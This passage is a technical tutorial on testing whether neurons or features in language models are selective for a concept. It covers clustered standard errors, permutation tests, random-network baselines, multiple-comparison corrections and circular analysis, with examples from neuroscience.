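Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. The more rewarding side switched at every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the action values of one session tended to correlate, positively or negatively, with those of another. The activity of a neuron that truly encoded action value would therefore also correlate with action values from other sessions. This objection is reasonable, and it makes the results more convincing for the brain areas that passed the test anyway.

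Shin and colleagues' simulated neurons are a less convincing check on the tests, because a fluctuation in them fades to about a tenth of its size within ten trials, whereas Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein were worried about drift over tens of trials. This probably explains why the two groups disagree about adding a neuron's previous spike counts to the regression, which worked on the simulated neurons but failed on neurons that drift for longer. The phase-randomisation tests on the real recordings are better evidence because they retain the slow fluctuations. The 2018 paper showed that the usual test could not support the claim, and the 2021 paper gives fairly good evidence that the claim still holds in many areas.

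A language model's activations can drift in the same way over a document, for example in a unit that follows the topic. Disease names also tend to cluster in stretches of text, so a token-by-token regression has the same risk. The equivalent of session permutation is to pair the activations from one document with the concept labels from others. This test would be too strict if all the documents had the same layout, for example if they were all abstracts that name a disease in the first sentence.

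### Standard errors that allow for clusters

In the example with 40 words, the simplest remedy is to average the ten activations for each word and compare the 20 disease averages with the 20 noun averages in an ordinary t test. This test has 38 degrees of freedom and the correct standard error of 0.117.

A cluster-robust standard error does the same job within a regression on the individual sentences:

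SE(β)² = Σ_g (Σ_i D̃ᵢ × eᵢ)² / (Σ D̃ᵢ²)²

Here eᵢ is the regression residual and D̃ᵢ is the part of the concept label that the covariates do not predict. The inner sum runs over the sentences i in cluster g, and the outer sum runs over the clusters. If the unit's activation is unusually high for a word in all ten sentences, that word's residuals add up before the squaring and increase the standard error. The formula needs no estimate of ρ, but it relies on having many clusters. It works tolerably when the clusters are 40 words, but when they are ten templates it tends to give standard errors that are too small.

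A model with random effects treats the words and templates as samples from larger populations:

A = α + β × D + γ × Z + u + v + w × D + e

Each word has its own shift u, and each template has its own shift v. The term w lets the disease effect differ between templates. The software estimates how much u, v and w vary, and the standard error of β reflects that variation.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made the classic case for random effects in 1973. Researchers who compared people's responses to two kinds of words treated the people as a sample of the population but the words as fixed. They then drew conclusions about the whole language, although their statistics supported conclusions only about the words they had tested. Clark argued that they should treat the words as a sample too, drawn from the language.

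Whether Clark's argument applies depends on the claim. If the researcher only wants to compare these 20 disease names with these 20 nouns, the words are fixed and only the sentences vary. The standard error is then 0.035, and the test will often correctly find a difference, because two lists of 20 words rarely have exactly the same average. But that result is weak evidence about diseases in general. For a concept like the days of the week, the list is complete, so there is no larger population of words to generalize to, although the sentences and templates are still samples.

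### Permuting labels and residuals

A permutation test needs no formula for the standard error. The researcher shuffles the concept labels many times, recalculates the statistic each time, and counts how often it is at least as extreme as the real one. The shuffling has to keep each cluster intact. In the 40-word example, the ten activations for a word stay together, and each shuffle assigns the disease label to a random 20 of the 40 words. There are about 138 billion ways to do this, too many to try them all, but a random sample of a few thousand is enough. Shuffling the labels of the 400 sentences individually would give the same 40% error rate as the naive t test.

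Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, state the general condition. A shuffle is valid if, under the null hypothesis, it leaves the joint distribution of the errors unchanged. They describe two schemes for clustered data:

- Whole-block permutation moves each cluster as a unit. It suits labels that are constant within a cluster, such as the disease label of a word. The clusters must be the same size.
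- Within-block permutation shuffles only inside each cluster. It suits labels that vary there, such as the two meanings of "thrush", or diseases and nouns in the same template.

If some words have more sentences than others, the researcher can permute the word averages instead, but the test is only approximate because an average of two sentences is noisier than an average of 20. For nested clusters, such as sentences within documents, *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) uses only the rearrangements that preserve the dependence at every level.

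A permutation test with few clusters cannot produce a very small p-value, which is appropriate because few clusters provide little evidence. If a researcher uses five templates for diseases and five different ones for nouns, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels to templates, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

Shuffling the labels removes their correlation with nuisance covariates such as word rarity. In the original example with 400 distinct words, disease names are rarer than everyday nouns, so the disease coefficient has a standard error of 0.071 with the real labels but a standard deviation of only 0.050 across shuffles. Using the coefficient as the test statistic would therefore give a false positive rate of about 17% instead of 5%. Winkler and colleagues advise using a statistic such as t, which accounts for the correlation between predictors.

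They also recommend the Freedman–Lane procedure, which keeps the real labels and covariates and shuffles only what the covariates cannot explain:

1. Regress the activation on the concept label and the covariates, and record the t value of the label.
2. Regress the activation on the covariates alone. Keep the fitted values and the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them to the fitted values. This creates artificial activations with the same covariate effects but no concept effect.
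4. Regress the artificial activations on the concept label and the covariates, and record the label's t value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times.
6. The p-value is the share of t values at least as extreme as the one from step 1, which counts as one of them.

When observations are clustered by word, step 3 moves all of a word's residuals together. In the 40-word example, the label and rarity are constant for each word, so it is easier to average over each word's sentences first and run the procedure on the 40 averages.

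Winkler and colleagues compared ten permutation methods in simulations with 12 to 96 observations. Freedman–Lane and a method that shuffles the residuals of the label gave the best results for false positives and power. Both are approximate because the true effects of the covariates are unknown.

*Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* warns against removing the covariates from both the activation and the label, as in the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, and then permuting the residuals without refitting the covariates. This procedure does not account for the degrees of freedom that the covariates used up, so the null distribution is too narrow, just as the standard errors are too small when a researcher splits the regression into steps.

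### Four null distributions

Shuffling the labels tests whether the difference between the classes could be due to chance, but it cannot reveal a confound. In the original invented example, where the unit responds only to rarity, the differences from shuffled labels scatter around zero with an SD of about 0.06, and the observed difference of 0.5 is far outside that range. The researcher needs a different null distribution to detect that rarity is responsible.

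Researchers can build a null distribution from pseudo-concepts. They draw 200 random non-disease words with the same distribution of rarity as the diseases, compare them with the everyday nouns as if they were a concept, and repeat this a thousand times. For the rarity unit, the pseudo-concepts' differences average 0.5 with an SD of about 0.035, and the diseases do not stand out from them. For the version of the unit with a true disease effect of 0.2, the diseases' difference averages 0.7, well above nearly all pseudo-concepts. This method requires a large pool of rare words, and each pseudo-concept needs the same number of words and sentences as the real one.

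Random words have no common subject, however, so a unit that responds to medicine in general would score higher on diseases than on any pseudo-concept. Real categories, such as drugs, organs or minerals, are a stricter comparison, but there are far fewer of them, so the test ranks diseases among a few dozen categories instead of giving a precise p-value.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for research on probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from many units at once. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and the researcher trains the probe to predict those labels. If the probe predicts them nearly as well as it predicts the real concept, it may simply have memorised words. A single unit with a fixed threshold can't memorise words because nothing is fitted, so a control task for it amounts to shuffling the labels by word.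 Control tasks become useful when the researcher fits something, such as a weighted combination of units, or picks the best unit among thousands.

The fourth null uses the same architecture with random weights. It shows how much selectivity can arise from the inputs and the architecture without training.

| Null distribution | What a result beyond it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
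| Labels shuffled by word | A chance difference between two lists of words | Every confound |
| Pseudo-concepts matched on covariates | The matched covariates | Unmatched properties, including a shared topic |
| Control tasks | Memorised words | Every confound that generalises to new words |
| Random weights | Selectivity that needs no training | Every confound the network learned |

The hypothetical rarity unit could easily pass the random-weights test. A network with random weights has no information about how often words occur, except what it can get from how the tokenizer splits them. The trained unit would therefore separate diseases from everyday nouns much better than a random unit, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that it responds to diseases, because it responds to rare words.

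### When a random network is selective too

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found locations in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several interpretability methods have a similar weakness, since they find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. In its demonstration, BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several combinations of units correlated with sentiment, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

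A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations. A probe can therefore tell "wonderful" from "awful" and learn which one goes with praise.

The paper proposes to run the same analysis on B networks with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer of trained BERT, but no layer differed significantly from 20 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random versions. A third test examined whether Pythia-160M encodes the location of places. Its baseline had randomised layers but kept the trained embeddings, and the final layers of the trained model clearly beat it.

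The sentiment result is weaker than it sounds. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer can be significant at the 0.05 level only if it beats all 20. No layer could remain significant after correcting for tests on several layers. The advantage over the random networks also rose across the later layers.

Sederberg and Nemenman (2019), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, found something similar when they simulated 14 networks of randomly connected neurons as a model of the brain. The networks received pulses at a low or a high average rate, scaled so that a network's total activity did not indicate the rate. On average, about 35% of the cells had an AUC outside the range that shuffled labels produced, though this share varied from 14% to 82% across networks. The cells were almost as selective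 as real neurons in a similar task.

The statistics are valid in that case, because the cells do respond differently to the two rates. Random connections happen to make some cells more sensitive to one of them. When Sederberg and Nemenman changed the rates from 8 and 16 pulses per second to 10 and 20, an average of 22% of cells gained or lost selectivity. A cell that changes like this is a poor candidate for a dedicated detector, even though it passed the test.

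If random networks have units as selective as the one under test, one can argue that the selectivity is not evidence that the trained network learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this argument to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model described each feature, and they scored the description by how well it identified the tokens on which the feature was active. In many settings, features from random versions of the Pythia models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. When they replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell to about chance, so the high scores in random networks seem to come from the tokens themselves.

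However, a claim of selectivity is about how a unit responds, not how it came to respond that way, so a unit in a random network that really responded more to diseases than to comparable words would be selective for diseases. Random networks also can't show whether a trained network uses a unit, because a random network's predictions are useless whether or not the researcher removes one of its units.

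Units with equal scores can also respond to different things. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in deeper layers. In the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in deeper layers. The average score could not distinguish these kinds of feature, because a feature for the token "asthma" and a feature for diseases may both be easy to describe, even though only the second would respond to "gout".

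The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. Heap and colleagues' random networks resembled the trained ones more closely when the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights than when they came from the start of training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder, either freezing some of its weights at random values or keeping them close to a random start. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When single features had to identify concepts, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. Such similar scores weaken the claim that the autoencoder found the network's own features, but they are not evidence against the network having learned the concepts.

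If units in a random network do equally well on the same test, that therefore refutes the claim that training produced the selectivity, but not the claim that a particular trained unit responds to diseases. For the latter claim, it is more useful to check whether the test was too easy. In a random network, a unit's activation may depend mostly on the token itself. If activations for the same word had a correlation of 0.9, about half of all such units would pass as disease-selective in a test that treated 400 sentences covering 40 different words as independent. Analysing the data by word would remove most of these false positives.

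Testing the units on new disease names makes the comparison with random networks more informative. A random network has not learned that "asthma" and "gout" are both diseases, so a unit that happens to favour one list of diseases should do no better than chance on another, unless shared endings such as "-itis" help it. If the trained unit also responds to the new names and the best units from several random networks do not, training is the most likely explanation. The researcher has to search each random network as thoroughly as the trained one, because the best of many thousands of random units will look selective on the list used to find it.

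## Correcting for a search over thousands of units

The highest-scoring of many unselective units can look selective by chance. Suppose a language model has 36 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each, 147,456 in all, and none of them responds to diseases or to anything else that differs between disease names and other nouns. A researcher compares each neuron's average activation on disease names with its average on other nouns and calculates z, the difference divided by its standard error.

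| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with p < 0.05 | 0.05 × 147,456 | 7,373 |
| Largest z, ignoring sign (median over repeated searches) | Exceeded by chance with probability 0.69 / 147,456 | 4.6 |
| Cohen's d of that neuron, 200 inputs per class | 4.6 × √(2/200) | 0.46 |
| Cohen's d of that neuron, 20 inputs per class | 4.6 × √(2/20) | 1.45 |

The last figure is too low, because z has heavier tails in small samples. The correct value is about 1.7, twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. These figures also assume that each neuron's p-value is valid by itself. If the researcher ignored clustering and the error rate was 40%, as in the test with ten sentences per word, about 59,000 neurons would pass.

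### The dead salmon

A scan of a dead salmon is the standard warning about such searches. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) compared the fish's signal while it was shown photographs with its signal during rest in 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan. At p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. None were significant after correction for multiple tests, even at a relaxed error rate of 0.25.

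The salmon search covered 8,064 voxels. The figure of 130,000 given in retellings such as Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* is the size of a typical scan. Chance alone would produce about eight significant voxels in the salmon. Finding sixteen is not surprising, because the software had smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels similar and false positives likely to occur in clumps.

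In a follow-up journal article, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging studies from 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. In five journals, the share was between 60% and 75%. At one conference poster session, it was 9 of 42.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* correlated the activations of a random BERT with sentiment, deliberately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and says the correlations would probably not survive correction. It calls this the easy case. Correction does not remove effects that are well beyond chance but no larger than those in a random network.

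### Four procedures on six p-values

Each correction controls one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the units declared selective, counted as zero if no units are declared selective.

*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) discusses six p-values from an experiment that compared six groups of mice with a control group. These p-values also show how four procedures differ. Here m is the number of tests, and i is the rank of a p-value, from smallest (i = 1) to largest (i = m).

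- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05 / m.
- Holm compares the i-th p-value with 0.05 / (m − i + 1). It starts with the smallest, stops at the first that is too large, and rejects the null hypotheses before it.
- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the i-th p-value with 0.05 × i / m. It finds the largest p-value that passes and rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even if some of them failed their own comparison.
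- Benjamini–Yekutieli does the same after dividing 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This sum is 2.45 for six tests and about 12.5 for 147,456.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
| 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
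| 0.101 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| 0.183 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| **Rejected** | **2** | **3** | **4** | **2** |

Bonferroni and Holm keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the units are correlated. Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. For 147,456 neurons, the two are almost identical, and the Bonferroni threshold is a z-score of about ±5.1.

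Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that it also does so under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a high test statistic for one unselective unit does not make high statistics for other units less likely. A search for units that respond either more or less to the concept uses two-sided tests, and for these the proof requires stronger assumptions. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure guarantees the same bound under any dependence.

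### One unit or a list of candidates

Now suppose that 1,000 of the 147,456 neurons are selective and that each has an expected z of 4, as the disease unit did in the researcher's matched-pairs test.

| Procedure | Cut-off for z | Selective neurons found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 979 | 7,323 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.7 | 622 | 33 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 4.4 | 330 | 1 |
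| Bonferroni | 5.1 | 136 | 0.05 |

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of candidates for further testing, where 33 mistakes among 655 neurons do little harm. Benjamini and Yekutieli suggest that a screening study may tolerate a false discovery rate higher than the usual 5%. But they advise controlling the family-wise error rate if the aim is to recommend one treatment based on the current experiment alone. A claim about one unit found by a search is similar to such a recommendation.

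The 5% chance of being a false positive is an average over the Benjamini–Hochberg list, so it doesn't apply to each neuron individually. False positives are concentrated near the cut-off. In this example, they make up about a quarter of the neurons that barely pass it.

The false discovery rate is an average, and correlation between units makes it even less informative about any single list. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which m true null hypotheses are all equivalent, so every test gives the same p-value. At a 5% false discovery rate, the list is empty 95% of the time and consists entirely of false positives the other 5%. The average proportion of false positives is still 5%, but a researcher who gets a long list of near-identical units can't assume that only 5% of them are mistakes.

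Controlling the family-wise error rate takes more data. To detect the disease effect of 0.2 with 80% probability, a researcher who chose the unit in advance would need about 100 matched words per class, while one who searched all 147,456 neurons and applied Bonferroni would need about 440. The number of words needed grows slowly beyond that, because searching ten times as many units raises the threshold only from 5.1 to 5.5.

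### The maximum statistic

Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be when units are correlated. If the 147,456 neurons consisted of groups of ten identical copies, there would really be only 14,746 tests, and a threshold of 4.6 would be enough. In practice nobody knows how much the units overlap, but a permutation test can take the overlap into account without estimating it:

1. Calculate the t value of every unit with the real concept labels.
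2. Shuffle the labels by word and recalculate every t value, using the same shuffle for all units.
3. Record the largest t value, ignoring sign, across all units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. Include the maximum from the real labels in the record.
5. The corrected p-value of a unit is the share of recorded maxima at least as large as its own t value.

Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that a search produces at least one false positive exactly when the largest statistic among the unselective units exceeds the threshold. A threshold that this maximum rarely exceeds therefore controls the family-wise error rate. Using the same shuffle for all units preserves the correlations between them. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* does this by permuting whole brain images. If the analysis includes covariates, the researcher can use the Freedman–Lane procedure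 and apply each shuffle of the residuals to every unit.

The statistic has to be comparable across units. If the researcher recorded the largest raw difference in activation, the few units with the widest range of activations would set the threshold for all the rest. Winkler and colleagues give this as a further reason to use t instead of a regression coefficient.

The method also needs far fewer shuffles than Bonferroni applied to permutation p-values. With J shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/J, so Bonferroni would need almost three million shuffles to reach its threshold of 0.05 / 147,456. A few thousand are enough for the maximum, because the corrected p-value only has to fall below 0.05.

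There is good evidence that the approach works on real data. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* repeatedly divided normal mice into two arbitrary groups and searched for differences in their brain images, so every positive was false. Permutation always controlled the family-wise error rate. Gaussian random field theory, a formula based on the smoothness of the images, produced a false positive in up to 62% of searches instead of the intended 5%.

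### Hidden tests

The number of units is usually only part of the search. The researcher may also have tried several analyses and kept the one that worked best:

| Choice | Options tried | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Read position | Last token of the noun, the next token, end of the sentence | 3 |
| Index and threshold | AUC, or informedness at three fixed thresholds | 4 |
| Concept definition | Diseases, diseases and symptoms, all medical terms | 3 |
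| Prompt set | Templates, corpus sentences | 2 |
| Covariate set | Rarity, rarity and word length, rarity and number of tokens | 3 |

These choices allow 216 analyses per neuron, or nearly 32 million tests.

The correction should also account for tests across layers and in both directions. A researcher who corrects for the 4,096 neurons of one layer but repeats the search in all 36 layers has up to an 84% chance of at least one false positive. Running a one-sided test in whichever direction each unit leans doubles the error rate.

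Bonferroni over all 32 million tests would require a z of about 6.0, which is too strict because the analyses reuse the same activations and mostly agree. A better correction is to include the analyses in the permutation test, by running all 216 on every unit after each shuffle and recording the best result. The results first have to be on a common scale, such as p-values. Each word has three labels, one for each concept definition, and the shuffle should move them together.

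This only covers the analyses that the researcher remembers and can repeat. Someone who adjusted the word list after looking at the first results can't reconstruct what they would have done if those results had been different. The remedies are to fix the analysis in advance or to re-test the chosen unit on held-out inputs.

Even a researcher who counts every test must decide which ones to correct together as a family. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite a 1979 study by Needleman and colleagues, which compared children with higher and lower lead exposure on 35 measures, divided into three groups. Controlling the family-wise error rate within each group of measures leaves six significant differences, but controlling it over all 35 leaves two. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives nine either way. For a claim about one unit, the family should include every test that could have led the researcher to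 make a similar claim.

### When almost every unit passes

With enough data, correction excludes almost no neurons. Suppose the researcher records a million independent tokens, half from medical texts and half from other texts. The standard error of Cohen's d is then 0.002, so a neuron passes Bonferroni correction if its measured d exceeds 0.01. The mean activation of almost any neuron in a trained network will differ by that much between two kinds of text.

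The averages do differ, so these are not false positives. But the null hypothesis of exactly zero difference was never plausible. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, make a similar point about a network's inputs. The output is a deterministic function of all of them, so changing any one will alter the output at least slightly. They therefore ask whether an input's effect is surprisingly large compared with that of plausible replacements.

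For a unit, the researcher can state a minimum effect δ and test the null hypothesis that the true effect lies between −δ and δ. When the standard error is small compared with δ, the test statistic is

z = (|estimated effect| − δ) / standard error

and only large positive values count as evidence. With δ = 0.2 on the scale of Cohen's d, a neuron with an estimated d of 0.05 has an ordinary z of 25 but a minimum-effect z of −75. A neuron with a d of 0.25 has a minimum-effect z of 25 and passes any correction. The four procedures for lists of p-values work as before. The permutation test needs modification, because shuffled labels represent an effect of zero, not of δ.

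The researcher should choose δ based on the claim, before seeing the results. If activations are normally distributed, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of only 0.56, which is too low for a useful detector, and an AUC of 0.75 requires a d of about 0.95. The researcher could also set δ to an effect size that most pseudo-concepts stay below, so that the unit has to respond more to diseases than to arbitrary groups of words.

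### A confounded unit passes every threshold

Correction, like a test with shuffled labels, protects only against chance, so it does not remove the rarity unit from the invented example. That unit's t value of 8.9 is far above the Bonferroni threshold of 5.1, and its corrected p-value is below one in a billion. Its d of 0.89 also exceeds most minimum effect sizes a researcher would set.

A search makes the problem worse because it ranks confounded units near the top. If 1% of the 147,456 neurons behaved like this one, nearly 1,500 would pass, and a list with a false discovery rate of 5% could consist almost entirely of rarity detectors. The 5% applies only to the null hypothesis the researcher tested, so a list based on raw differences shows only that most of its units have different averages in the two classes.

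The researcher should therefore match the inputs or adjust for the covariates first, then correct the p-values from that analysis. Confounded units can still pass the corrected test if the covariates are imperfect. When the word counts have a reliability of 0.7, the rarity unit's adjusted t value is 2.2 with 400 words, which would not survive correction, and 7.0 with 4,000 words, which would.

### Two published searches

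Burns and colleagues were early to correct for multiple tests in interpretability, although they tested parts of the input, such as words or image regions, instead of units. One of their methods replaces a part with many random alternatives, calculates a p-value from the resulting outputs, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg across all the parts tested in that input. They recommend Benjamini–Yekutieli if the researcher needs guaranteed control of the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests.

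Burns and colleagues' method has the same limit on small p-values as other permutation tests. If only one of 100 words matters, its p-value has to be 0.0005 or less to be detected, which takes about 2,000 replacements per word. They considered this too slow for large models and proposed a faster method with one replacement per part. Its guarantee is much weaker when the researcher pools results from many inputs. With ten parts per input, a nominal false discovery rate of 5% guarantees only that the actual rate is at most 50%, although the method usually did better in their simulations.

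Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, searched the 458,752 MLP neurons of a Llama 3 model for ones that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They used 2,400 unfinished sentences for the search:

1. For each sentence, they marked the 5% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the predicted next word.
2. For each word class, they kept the 100 neurons per layer with the most marks. Because the lists overlapped, this left 6,623 neurons.
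3. For each of these, a chi-squared test compared the distribution of its marks over the four classes with how common the classes were in the data.
4. They kept the 5,228 neurons with p < 0.05.

The study mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the 6,623 neurons had a preference and the tests were valid, about 331 (5%) would pass, so chance alone can't explain the 5,228 that did. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction would probably have removed few of them, because its cut-off is close to the uncorrected one when most p-values are small.

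The selection in step 2 is a bigger problem than the missing correction. A neuron could enter the test because it happened to receive many marks for nouns, and the test then counted the same marks as evidence of a preference for nouns. The true search therefore covered all 458,752 neurons. Saki Norouzi and colleagues also tried three sizes for the lists in step 2 and two versions of the chi-squared test, and chose between them partly based on later results.

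Their follow-up on other sentences is stronger evidence. A classifier predicted the class of the next word with an average accuracy of 84%, using only whether each selected neuron was among the top contributors. But the reported accuracies were the same before and after the chi-squared filter in nearly every layer, so the filter seems to have contributed little.

When they disabled the selected neurons, the predicted word changed class 41% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. Random neurons are a lenient control, as in Wilam's experiment, in this case because the selected neurons were already among the largest contributors to the model's predictions. A stricter control would disable equally influential neurons with no preference for any word class, which might be found among the 1,395 that failed the chi-squared test.

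## Re-testing a unit that was chosen for being selective

A threshold strict enough for a search over thousands of units keeps out most chance findings, but it also exaggerates the effects of the units that pass. Suppose a neuron has a true Cohen's d of 0.3 between disease names and matched nouns. With 200 inputs per class, the standard error of d is 0.1, so the Bonferroni threshold of |z| = 5.1 corresponds to a measured d of 0.51. The researcher will report this neuron only if chance raises its measured d to at least 0.51, which happens about 2% of the time. When it does, the reported d averages 0.55.

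| True d | Chance of passing | Average measured d when the neuron passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 97% | 0.71 |

This selection bias affects even neurons that really are selective. When a neuron barely passes, its score is almost useless as an estimate, because it would be nearly the same whether the true d was 0.2 or 0.5. More data reduces the bias. With 800 inputs per class, the neuron with a true d of 0.3 passes 82% of the time, and its reported score averages 0.32.

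An inflated score can also lead a researcher to use too few words in the next experiment. A researcher who believes that d is 0.55 will calculate that 52 words per class give an 80% chance of detecting the effect again. If the true d is 0.3, the chance is about 33%, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the neuron was a false positive.

Selecting inputs by their activations causes a similar bias. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists the retrospective removal of "outliers" among its examples. Suppose a unit has no preference for diseases, but the researcher drops the 10% of disease names with the lowest activations because they seem atypical. With 200 words per class, this produces a d of about 0.2 and a t value of about 2.

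### The debate over circular analysis

Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping, because the researcher uses the same data to select something and then to measure it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how badly it can distort results. They used brain scans of people who judged either whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels that differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones.

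Kriegeskorte and colleagues' classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. The training and test runs were separate, but they had used data from the test runs to help select the voxels. When they selected voxels independently of the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, still significantly above chance.

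Their other demonstration shows that correcting for multiple tests does not solve the problem. They simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to C or D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly controlling the family-wise error rate, and then compared A with B in the same data. The search tended to select voxels where noise had raised the response to A. As a result, the response to A was significantly higher than the response to B at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations.

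A researcher could make this mistake by searching for units that respond more to diseases than to tools, then reusing the disease activations to show that the chosen unit responds more to diseases than to symptoms. The unit would tend to have unusually high activations on those particular diseases, so it would appear selective in the second comparison too.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also examined the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42%, and another 14% gave too little information to judge. The distortion could be small or irrelevant to a paper's main claim, so they did not conclude that all these papers were wrong.

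In the same year, Vul, Harris and colleagues made a more pointed criticism in a paper about "puzzlingly high correlations" between brain activity and emotion or personality. They argued that many such studies had selected voxels for their correlation with a trait and then reported the correlation in those same voxels, which inflates the result. With 16 participants, a correlation has to exceed 0.74 to reach p < 0.001. A voxel with a true correlation of 0.4 would pass that threshold only about 3% of the time, but when it did, its measured correlation would be about 0.8.

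Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied with "Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo", which defended the field. Yarkoni's reply attributed the inflated correlations to low statistical power. Yarkoni's explanation is compatible with Vul's because low power makes selection bias worse, as the table of true and measured d shows.

Some of the participants later wrote a joint paper, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, for which Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues individually answered the same 14 questions and then drafted a consensus. All five, including Vul, agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size. Nichols thought circularity caused very few false positives, whereas false positives from ignoring the multiple-testing problem were still widespread. He would allow researchers to publish circular estimates if they were clearly labelled,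 but Kriegeskorte and Vul would not, because readers cannot know how inflated the estimates are.

For a claim about one unit, the stricter position is more sensible. Nichols objected that research budgets rarely allow a second experiment just to measure an effect's size. That objection is serious when each participant needs time in a scanner, but running a language model on a few hundred more sentences costs very little. The usual obstacle with a language model is a shortage of new words for the concept.

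### Splitting the inputs

The simplest remedy is to select the unit on one part of the inputs and measure it on another:

1. Before recording any activations, divide the inputs into a selection part and a test part, keeping each cluster together. Check that both parts have a similar range of rarity, length and other covariates.
2. Make every choice on the selection part. This includes the unit, the read position, the index, the covariates, the shape of the adjustment and any detection threshold.
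3. Write down these choices and the expected direction of the effect.
4. Run the analysis once on the test part, and report the estimate and its confidence interval whatever they turn out to be.
5. If the result is disappointing, collect new inputs before trying another unit or analysis. A test part that has influenced a choice is now part of the selection data.

Step 1 is the easiest to get wrong. In the earlier example, 40 words appeared in ten sentences each, and half of the variance in activation lay between words. If a researcher searches 147,456 unselective neurons of this kind using five sentences per word, then re-tests the best one on the other five, its class difference will be about 0.56 in the selection part and still about 0.47 in the test part. The difference persists because the neuron happens to respond more strongly to these 20 disease names, which appear in both parts. Even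 a t test that correctly averages over sentences gives t ≈ 3.8. If the researcher had split the words instead, the expected difference in the test part would be zero.

The joint paper reports agreement on the same issue in brain-scanning studies: a claim about the population requires different participants for selection and testing, while a claim about only the participants studied requires separate scans of the same people. In tests of a unit, disease names correspond to participants, so a claim about diseases in general requires testing the unit on names that weren't used to select it.

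If both words and templates matter, both need to be split between the selection and test parts. With 40 words and ten templates, the selection part could use 20 words in five templates, and the test part could use the other 20 words in the other five templates. Half of the 400 combinations then go unused because they pair a word from one part with a template from the other.

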